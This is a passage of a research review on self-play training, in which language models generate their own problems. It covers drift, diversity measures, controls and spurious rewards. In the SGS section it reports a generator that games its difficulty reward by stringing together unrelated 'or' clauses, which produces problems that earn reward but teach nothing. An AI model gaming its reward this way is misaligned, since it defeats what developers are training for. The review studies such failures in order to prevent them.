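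Pu and colleagues' filter requires a single repeatable output, which open-ended prompts don't have. A filter for such prompts could check whether a request to translate a text includes the text, or whether two instructions contradict each other. A model would have to make those judgements. If it missed one bad prompt in twenty, it would match the 5% leak that had already made reward diverge from accuracy. Song and colleagues' results also suggest keeping that model separate from the policy, so that it doesn't become more lenient as the policy changes.

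## Long training runs: how generated problems drift

Generated problems can become useless over a long run even if every problem that passes the filter is valid. Formal mathematics is a good place to observe this, because the compiler for Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts only correct proofs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes a system for Lean called Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which researchers at Stanford ran for over 200 rounds.

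### A target and a guide

The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems from a public collection of mathematics problems translated automatically into Lean. Translation errors can make a theorem false, so the researchers removed theorems that GPT-5 mini judged impossible or whose negation an existing model could prove. They also removed easy ones.

SGS adds a third model, the guide, which scores the generator's problems and stays fixed throughout training. The policy, generator and guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the policy attempts every theorem eight times. For each theorem the policy has never proved (the target), the generator writes a simpler one that should help to prove it. The policy attempts the new theorem eight times, and the guide compares it with the target. The policy then trains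 on correct proofs of any theorem, original or generated, that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

The generator's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but it drops to 0 if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the round. The second is the guide's score:

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the guide's whole score is 0.

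For example, the target might be the statement that a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 for all positive a, b and c. The generator proposes that x/y + y/x ≥ 2 for all positive x and y. Using this three times proves the target, so the guide might give it 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, for a score of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the policy proves the new theorem in three of eight attempts, the first number is 0.625 and the reward is 0.625 × 7 = 4.375. SGS rescales each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so if the lowest reward in the round is 0 and the highest is 7, this theorem's reward becomes 0.625.

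If the generator had instead written "x/y + y/x ≥ 2, or x² = 7y, or y < x − 4, or xy = 1", the statement would still be true because its first clause is. But the policy would have to work out which clause it can prove, and it might succeed only once in eight attempts. The solve-rate part of the reward would then rise to 0.875, so the generator would earn more for this cluttered version without a guide, but it earns nothing with the guide because a string of unrelated clauses has a complexity of 4.

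The formula is more lenient about relevance. A simple theorem unrelated to the target can get 1 for relevance and still score 4 out of 8. The researchers developed the scoring instructions by reading problems from a long test run and penalising the flaws they found, so the instructions mainly protect against kinds of drift that people had already noticed.

### What the long run achieved

The researchers counted the share of the 3,323 theorems that the policy had proved at least once. To estimate where this share would level off, they fitted the curve

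R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of outputs generated so far, R₀ the starting share, A the level the curve approaches (the asymptote), C_mid the midpoint and B the steepness.

The baselines were three reinforcement learning algorithms that trained the policy on the original theorems alone, each with a tuned learning rate. SGS's asymptote was 7% higher than the best baseline's, and its actual score passed that baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

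After 6.3 million generations, the small model trained with SGS had also proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proves with four attempts at each, though the DeepSeek model is almost a hundred times larger. The result shows how much a small model can gain from long training. It doesn't show that the small model is the better prover, because by then it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on the successes. All these scores count theorems used in training, so they don't measure how well the policy proves new ones.

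The baseline left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million generations. SGS proved almost 10% of these, but took 8 million generations to do so. This comparison somewhat overstates SGS's advantage, because the set contains only theorems the baseline failed to prove, and a second run of the baseline would probably have proved a few of them by luck.

### Removing the target, the training and the guide

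When the researchers removed both the target and the guide, and just asked the generator for a Lean theorem, SGS did no better than the baseline. The generator still wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but training on them didn't help the policy prove the original ones. Removing only the guide left SGS well above the baseline, so the improvement depended on the target.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of targeting unproved theorems, because a generator without a target also gets no information about what kind of mathematics the collection contains. Giving it theorems drawn at random from all 3,323, proved or not, would separate the two effects.

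The researchers also looked at the last 300 theorems that SGS proved. As the policy came closer to proving a theorem, it trained on more of the problems written for that theorem. This could mean that the generated problems were useful steps, but it could also mean that the policy was improving at everything.

Another version kept the targets but froze the generator. It beat the baseline but did worse than the versions with a trained generator, whether or not they used the guide. The policy soon learned to prove most of what the frozen generator wrote, which left fewer and fewer generated problems to train on. Once those run out, SGS is the same as the baseline.

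Training the generator without the guide avoided this shortage but caused drift. After about 4 million generations, the generator began to produce many more problems that the policy could train on, but their conclusions were increasingly strings of "or" clauses. Eventually, over 80% of its problems had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. As Wei and colleagues had warned, a generator can keep its problems at a difficulty that earns reward without teaching the policy anything useful. With the guide, conclusion length and the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to those of the original theorems.

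Yet this drift did little measurable harm. The fitted asymptote was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When the researchers refitted the SGS curve to 100 random halves of its data, the asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%, as much as removing the guide did. These checks measure only the uncertainty of fitting one run, and a second run could differ by more. SGS with the guide was also ahead throughout training, but a cumulative score preserves an early lead, so this is weaker evidence of the guide's benefit than it seems.

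The loss may have been small because the worst drift came late, after the policy had proved most of the theorems it would prove, and because the policy trained on the original theorems throughout. A system that trained only on generated problems would have less protection against drift.

### How a repetitive policy starves the generator

The generator also depends on variety in the policy's answers. Suppose the policy can approach a theorem in two ways, only one of which works. If it chooses each half the time, eight attempts will almost always include both, and the generator gets a reward that reflects the problem's difficulty. If training has made the policy choose one approach 99% of the time, there is a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that all eight attempts use that approach. They then all succeed or all fail, and the generator usually gets no reward.

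Entropy measures this variety. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for 99 to 1. When the researchers trained the SGS policy with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, its entropy fell quickly and the solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. The generator stopped learning, and the asymptote was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated problems.

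SGS uses an algorithm that ignores any theorem the policy proves more than half the time, so it doesn't keep reinforcing proofs the policy is already likely to produce. Entropy stayed stable in the run with this algorithm. The paper suggests that CISPO might also work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, but it doesn't test either.

### Different stories, same skill

A generator can also repeat itself in ways that comparing words won't detect. "A farm has 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs; how many are rabbits?" has little wording in common with "A car park has 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels; how many are cars?", but both lead to x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94.

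R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording in the same batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training while repetition of the underlying skills rose. To measure that repetition, they had a language model turn each question into a short Python function with generic variable names. A second model converted each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar methods of solution had similar vectors. The chicken and car questions should have almost identical vectors.

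R-Diverse stores the vectors from earlier rounds and penalises the generator for returning to them:

0.5 × max(0, nearest − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average − 0.25),

where "nearest" is the new question's similarity to the closest stored one and "average" its mean similarity to all of them. If these are 0.9 and 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The most a question can earn for medium difficulty is 0.5, so repeating an old skill costs over half the reward. R-Diverse also uses the new similarity measure within each batch, and draws 30% of the policy's training questions from earlier rounds.

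As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. The levels are hard to interpret because GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, but the trends are more informative. The number of earlier questions grows each round, so duplicates should become more common even if the generator doesn't change, which makes the fall with R-Diverse more impressive. However, the three earlier questions were selected using the same similarity measure that R-Diverse trains against, so this check could miss repetition that the measure doesn't detect.

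With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, about where it started. R-Diverse kept improving and reached 52.6. It scored 49.6 without the stored questions and 50.5 without the skill-based measure. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the full version's score on one 30-question competition varied between 2% and 16% from round to round, enough to shift the average by two points.

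More variety doesn't guarantee usable questions. Li and colleagues publish several sequences of questions to illustrate rising difficulty. One question from the fifth round uses φ(n), the count of whole numbers up to n that share no factor with n other than 1. It defines n as "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n) by each divisor of n always leaves a prime remainder. But 1 is a divisor of every n, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no such number exists and the question has no answer.

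### Blocking words at random

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent repetition without measuring it during training. For each batch, the method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the generator could use, except those needed for formatting. The generator can't rely on one template, because some of the template's words may be blocked in the next batch.

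One of several scores used to measure drift is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. A set of 100 identical questions scores 1, and a set of 100 questions with nothing in common scores 100. A set split evenly between copies of two unrelated questions scores 2. For ordinary R-Zero with eight-billion-parameter models, the Vendi score of all questions generated so far rose only from 40 to 42 over five rounds. With 25% of tokens blocked, it rose from 51 to 57.

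Most of the damage in ordinary R-Zero occurred between the first and second rounds. The policy's average score on new questions rose from 0.71 to 0.92, well above the 0.7 at which the filter rejects a question as too easy. Word overlap among questions and the share of questions unlike any from earlier rounds barely changed, so developers who tracked only these two common measures would have missed the problem.

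The answer keys also drifted, even with blocked tokens. In this version of R-Zero, the policy trains on answers that the generator supplies. In one generated question, Sophie has 126 seeds and plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The answer key gives 92 as the number left, but the correct answer is 34. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the share of correct keys fell over five rounds from 81% to 38% in ordinary R-Zero and from 62% to 32% with blocked tokens. In the last round, blocking tokens raised the number of medium-difficulty questions from 510 to 1,408. The number of those with correct keys about doubled, from 163 to 325, but their share fell from 32% to 23%.

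Eight-billion-parameter models averaged 43.8 over six benchmarks with 25% of tokens blocked, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero. About 3.7 of the 4.4 points came from three competitions with 100 problems in total, so the gain is uncertain even though each figure averages three runs. With four-billion-parameter models, blocking 15% raised the average by one point, and blocking 25% lowered it by almost two.

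Dineen and colleagues then tested the questions separately from the training loop. They took the last round's questions from both eight-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new four-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the blocked generator's questions averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary generator's questions. This is better evidence that the questions themselves had improved, at least among those with confirmed answers.

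The method didn't help everywhere. When a larger generator wrote problems for a smaller policy, blocking tokens lowered the average from 38.8 to 37.4. On a small model already trained to follow instructions, self-play brought no consistent gain with or without blocking.

### Anchoring the generator to human questions

SGS limits drift by giving the generator a real theorem each time. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, take a similar approach for questions in ordinary language. Their system, R-Few, shows the generator zero to five randomly chosen human examples before it writes a question. The examples come from a pool of 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The policy also trains on questions from the pool that are moderately difficult for it.

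Yu and colleagues tracked the questions' length, difficulty and variety of word pairs. With R-Zero, the variety score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered. But questions became much longer during the recovery, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even if their content is no more varied. Comparing samples with the same number of words would avoid this false recovery. R-Few kept both variety and length steady.

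Yu and colleagues measured difficulty by having Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the generated questions and counting how often an untrained eight-billion-parameter model disagreed with Gemini's answers. Difficulty rose with both R-Zero and R-Few. They attribute R-Zero's increase mainly to longer questions and R-Few's to harder reasoning, though they didn't test this by shortening the questions.

Yu and colleagues' R-Zero questions became long and hard, while Dineen and colleagues' became too easy. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues tested the questions on a fixed model, while Dineen and colleagues tested them on a policy that was improving. The two groups also trained R-Zero with different settings. A check for one symptom, such as excessive length, may therefore miss a different problem in another run of the same system.

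These are the average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because R-Few's policy also trained on as many as 11,600 human questions. Training the policy on those questions without giving any to the generator would show how much the examples helped. For the smaller policy, training on the whole human collection, as General-Reasoner did, still worked better than generating questions from a small part of it.

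Yu and colleagues also ran R-Few without training the generator, and the larger policy's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in general reasoning. In a separate experiment, they used human examples from one subject at a time, and the examples tended to help most on test questions in the same subject. Developers can therefore steer training by choosing what goes into the pool, but a pool of web questions will steer it towards web questions, which may differ from what an assistant's users ask.

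### Drift around a single problem

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave the generator a single target problem for the whole run. They trained a separate generator and policy for each of 28 difficult programming problems, for 50 steps, on practice problems related to the target. The generator also wrote a reference program for each practice problem, which they ran to get the correct outputs.

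They recorded several signs of drift but didn't use them in training. The number of invalid problems fell, the generator's entropy rose gradually, and the policy's entropy stayed stable. New batches kept adding variety, as measured by a Vendi score calculated from the reference programs. But the wording of the practice problems became more similar to the target at first, then less similar for the rest of the run.

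That later decline may not be harmful. In one target problem, the solver must find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. A useful practice problem is just to count how many numbers in the list each divisor divides. This is a step towards the solution but a different task, so similar wording is a poor measure of relevance. Most of the improvement on the targets came in the first ten training steps, and performance then held steady.

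The system gave the generator its target and recent practice problems at every step, and filled two-thirds of each training batch with earlier problems. Either feature might have limited drift, but Yoshiyama and colleagues didn't test them separately. Fifty steps may also be too few for the kind of collapse that occurred in SGS without its guide. The researchers could test whether the later problems were still useful by training one new policy on problems from the first ten steps and another on the same number of problems from the last ten, then comparing the two on the target.

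## Comparisons that hold prompts and compute fixed

A claim that the targeting itself helped needs controls that rule out other explanations, such as new prompts, longer training or more computing time:

- An equal number of untargeted prompts from the same generator. If these work as well, the benefit came from having new prompts, or from their variety or length.
- Fresh human prompts. If these work as well, there was no need to generate any. A stricter version selects the human prompts with the same measurement, which the eva experiments didn't do.
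- More training on the old prompts, since the policy may not have finished learning from them.
- A frozen generator with its own weights, to show what training the generator adds.
- Equal total computing, including what the generator uses.
- A tuned baseline. A bad learning rate or an awkward test format can make the baseline look worse than it is.
- A test set that nobody built from model failures. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, writing against a model helped on adversarial tests and slightly hurt on most others.

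Comparing methods on the same number of prompts tests something different from comparing them with the same compute. Suppose a targeted method samples eight answers to each of 10,000 seed prompts to find the model's weaknesses, then writes 10,000 new prompts and samples eight answers to each for training, for a total of 160,000 answers. An untargeted method skips the first step, so it could train on 20,000 new prompts with the same amount of sampling. Comparing 10,000 prompts of each kind shows whether targeted prompts are better than the same number of untargeted ones, while giving the untargeted method 20,000 shows whether targeting is a better use of the extra sampling than training on more prompts.

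### Hard prompts and preference training

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, held the number of prompts fixed and generated none. They ranked the 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty for a given policy, sampling ten responses to each and averaging the reward model's scores. A low average meant a hard prompt. They then trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of five responses per prompt. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval scores:

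| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The last column averages three random draws. For Tulu, their results ranged from 28.2 to 30.8, so random variation between draws doesn't explain the gap. Removing the hardest quarter from the full set slightly improved both weaker policies.

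Training on only the easiest 30% worked better still. Tulu scored 5.4 points higher on AlpacaEval and 6.0 points higher on Arena-Hard than it did with a random 30%, and it also scored higher than with the full set. The 30% share was the one that scored best on AlpacaEval, so the gain there is probably inflated, though the gain on Arena-Hard may not be.

Xiao and colleagues tried to make the hard prompts useful by choosing the preferred response from 20 samples, or by taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither method helped, nor did training on easy prompts first. They conclude that the policy's capacity is the limit. Unanswerable prompts could produce the same pattern, since a better preferred response can't fix them, but the result for Llama fits the capacity explanation better, because a stronger policy couldn't answer an unanswerable prompt either.

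This is compatible with eva, which favours prompts with high regret rather than low average reward. The four invented prompts from the eva round have average rewards of 0.92 for the capital of France, 0.70 for the email, 0.55 for the dinner plan and 0.16 for the Welsh translation with no sentence to translate. The Welsh prompt ranks as the hardest by average reward, although no policy could do it. eva's measure ranks the dinner plan first because its best answer is so much better than its worst. In eva's ablations, favouring prompts with low average rewards did slightly worse than drawing all prompts equally often, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues.

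The two measures can overlap, though, as they did in eva's lowest-scoring category of prompts. If the hardest quarter in Xiao and colleagues' experiment contained many prompts with wide gaps, their result would count against eva's kind of targeting, at least for weak policies. Splitting that quarter by gap and training on each half would settle whether it does. Both results could hold, because eva's policy was already trained to follow instructions, and hard prompts did almost no harm to the Llama model that was also trained that way.

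Xiao and colleagues also found that a prompt's difficulty is only partly specific to one policy. Two policies' difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.68, and the policies shared more than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in their hardest quarters. If targeting helps, a developer could therefore get some of the benefit by measuring a different model. Wallace and colleagues' writers did something similar when they worked against a model that nobody updated.

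### Self-play and ordinary reinforcement learning

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether Absolute Zero gives a policy new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training makes familiar solutions more likely and rare ones less likely, pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls.

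The trained models, with three and seven billion parameters, did better than their base models at small k. They did slightly worse at large k, but that difference was not statistically significant. So there is no sign here that the generated problems taught the models to solve anything they couldn't already solve occasionally.

Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't go beyond the base model. If a solution has zero probability at the start, the policy never samples it, so training never rewards it. But a language model gives almost every string some small probability, so this strict version rarely applies. In their practical version, the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow by at most a factor of C per update. If C were 1.1, the total could grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 updates. This limit makes large changes unlikely in short runs but doesn't rule them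 out in long ones.

The direct comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning measures how many parameters training left unchanged, not the models' accuracy. Self-play left about 46% of the seven-billion-parameter model's parameters unchanged, fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning and more than imitation of worked examples. The other models were public ones trained on different data for different lengths of time, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of generated prompts.

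In their most relevant experiment, Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero's generator R-Zero's reward, which favours a 50% solve rate. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and they infer that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system. They still call the generator the critical component for improvement, but their experiments don't establish this. They trained a version with a frozen generator but report only its entropy, which stayed higher than in the standard version.

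### Random rewards

Another control keeps the prompts and the training procedure but removes the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and randomly rewarded each answer with 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer key.

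Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with such rewards. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards clearly worked better for Qwen too. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

A habit that Qwen had already learned explains part of the gain. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python-like code, which it had no way to run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28.0% of the time. Training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. But if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, which is about half of the observed gain, so something else must have changed.

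A later version of the paper attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates could therefore reinforce what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything directly, and that clipping mainly makes its answers less varied. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, contrary to the earlier results.

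Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

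Memory may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless token strings, with and without an instruction to do mathematics. The results differed sharply between the two conditions, so a prompt's wording can affect what a policy gains even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

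An untuned baseline can exaggerate gains too. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, found that adding meaningless filler text to the test prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4% without any training. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score the untrained model gets without its chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with official scores, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

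Many self-play experiments also start from Qwen models and test them on mathematics. An improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that the generated problems taught it anything, because training may only have reinforced behavior it already had. Comparing targeted and untargeted runs on the same model is more informative, because both can benefit from that existing behavior.

The share of the gain that comes from training the generator is harder to interpret. Absolute Zero gained 7.0 points, of which 5.6 remained without generator training, so that training accounts for 1.4 points, or a fifth of the gain. If random rewards on the same problems would have given 4 points, it would account for almost half of the remaining 3. SQLM's run with rewards only for the answer format comes closest to a random-reward control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including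 such runs routinely.

### Equal computing time

*CompassPlay* contains the comparison closest to equal compute. Its run without a generator reward used 70 GPU-hours, and its run with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward used 71. The reward raised the code score by 1.9 points but did not improve the mathematics score.

However, the run without the reward still measured the solve rate of new problems, which an untargeted generator doesn't need to do. In the run with the difficulty reward, this measurement took 72 of the 163 seconds in each step. A control that skipped it could probably fit about 80% more steps into the same time, and might close the gap on code.

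The advantage of CompassPlay's own reward, which adds about a minute of gradient calculations to each step, also shrinks when compute is equal. At 69 GPU-hours each, it led the difficulty reward by 1.0 points on code and 0.7 on mathematics, compared with 1.5 and 2.7 in the main results. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward led on both. The equal-compute figures come from single checkpoints, so they are noisier than the main results, which average the last quarter of training.

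A saving in computing time can also sound more impressive than the corresponding gain in score. CompassPlay saved 40% in the theorem-proving experiment, but after 150 iterations it had proved only 21 more theorems than the difficulty reward (2,031 versus 2,010). When progress is slow, a lead that small can correspond to many hours of computing.

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained generator with a fixed one under matching settings, using three random seeds. The generator writes questions and answers from textbook passages. Its reward estimates how much training on a question would improve the policy on a small set of reference questions, much as CompassPlay's does. Starting from an OLMo model already trained to follow instructions, INFUSER beat the fixed generator on 10 of 13 benchmarks. This result matters because OLMo barely responded to random rewards in Shao and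 colleagues' experiments. With Qwen, a trained generator with 8 billion parameters also beat a frozen one with 32 billion on mathematics and code.

But the validation curves compare the versions by training iteration, which leaves out the compute used to train the generator. The trained generator also benefits from the reference questions, which a fixed generator never uses. The OPT-Zero comparison has a similar imbalance in compute, since the version without generator training could have run almost 50% longer in the time saved.

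### Controls and differences

The table gives differences in points on each experiment's own tests, so the sizes of the differences aren't comparable between rows. A plus sign means targeting did better. "Missing" means no comparison isolates targeting or generator training.

| Experiment | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Random sequences from the same generator | Better on all three tasks |
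| PAIRED | Random levels | +40 and +18 on two mazes |
| Sampling for Learnability, single robot | Random levels | About 0 on average; better on the worst levels |
| ACCEL; *Dreaming in Code* | Earlier methods, some also targeted | Missing |
| *Adversarial NLI* | Same number of ordinary examples | +28 on first-round adversarial tests; within 0.5 on ordinary ones |
| *Beat the AI* | Same number of ordinary questions | −2.8 to −10.7 on ordinary questions |
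| Kaushik and colleagues, RoBERTa | Same number of questions written with no model | +9.2 on adversarial tests; −1.3 on others |
| *Models in the Loop* | Same number of questions written with no model | +6.8 |
| Wallace and colleagues, ALBERT | Writers facing a fixed model | +1.2 |
| eva | Same rewriting, seeds drawn equally | +2.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Same number of easier prompts from the pool | −0.5 to −5.3 |
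| SPADE | Fixed set from the untrained model | +6.9, with other changes |
| Absolute Zero | No generator training, shared weights | +1.4 |
| Absolute Zero in *CompassPlay* | The same, at equal computing | +1.9 on code; −0.3 on mathematics |
| Chae and colleagues | A different targeted reward | Missing |
| SQLM | No generator training, shared weights | +1.4 to +4.8 |
| OPT-Zero | No generator training, shared weights | +6.5 |
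| SPICE | Fixed, larger generator | +1.9 to +4.2 |
| *INFUSER*, OLMo | Fixed generator | Ahead on 10 of 13 benchmarks |
| DiagEvo; R-Diverse; vocabulary dropout | R-Zero, also targeted | Missing |
| R-Few, larger policy | No generator training | +3.0 on mathematics; +1.5 on general reasoning |
| SGS | Generator given no target or guide | About 7% higher fitted ceiling |
| SCOPE | Generator frozen after one iteration | +2.6 |
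| J-Zero | None for the generator | Missing |
| Language Self-Play | Existing prompts; no untargeted generator | −0.3 |
| *Survive or Collapse* | None | Missing |
| Rainbow Teaming | None | Missing |
| Zheng and colleagues, no diversity reward | Fixed prompts; no untargeted generator | 0.5 to 2.2 fewer successful attacks per 100 |
| Self-RedTeam | Fixed prompts; no untargeted rewriting | 2.0 and 13.3 fewer successful attacks per 100 |
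| AdvGRPO | Other targeted methods | Missing |
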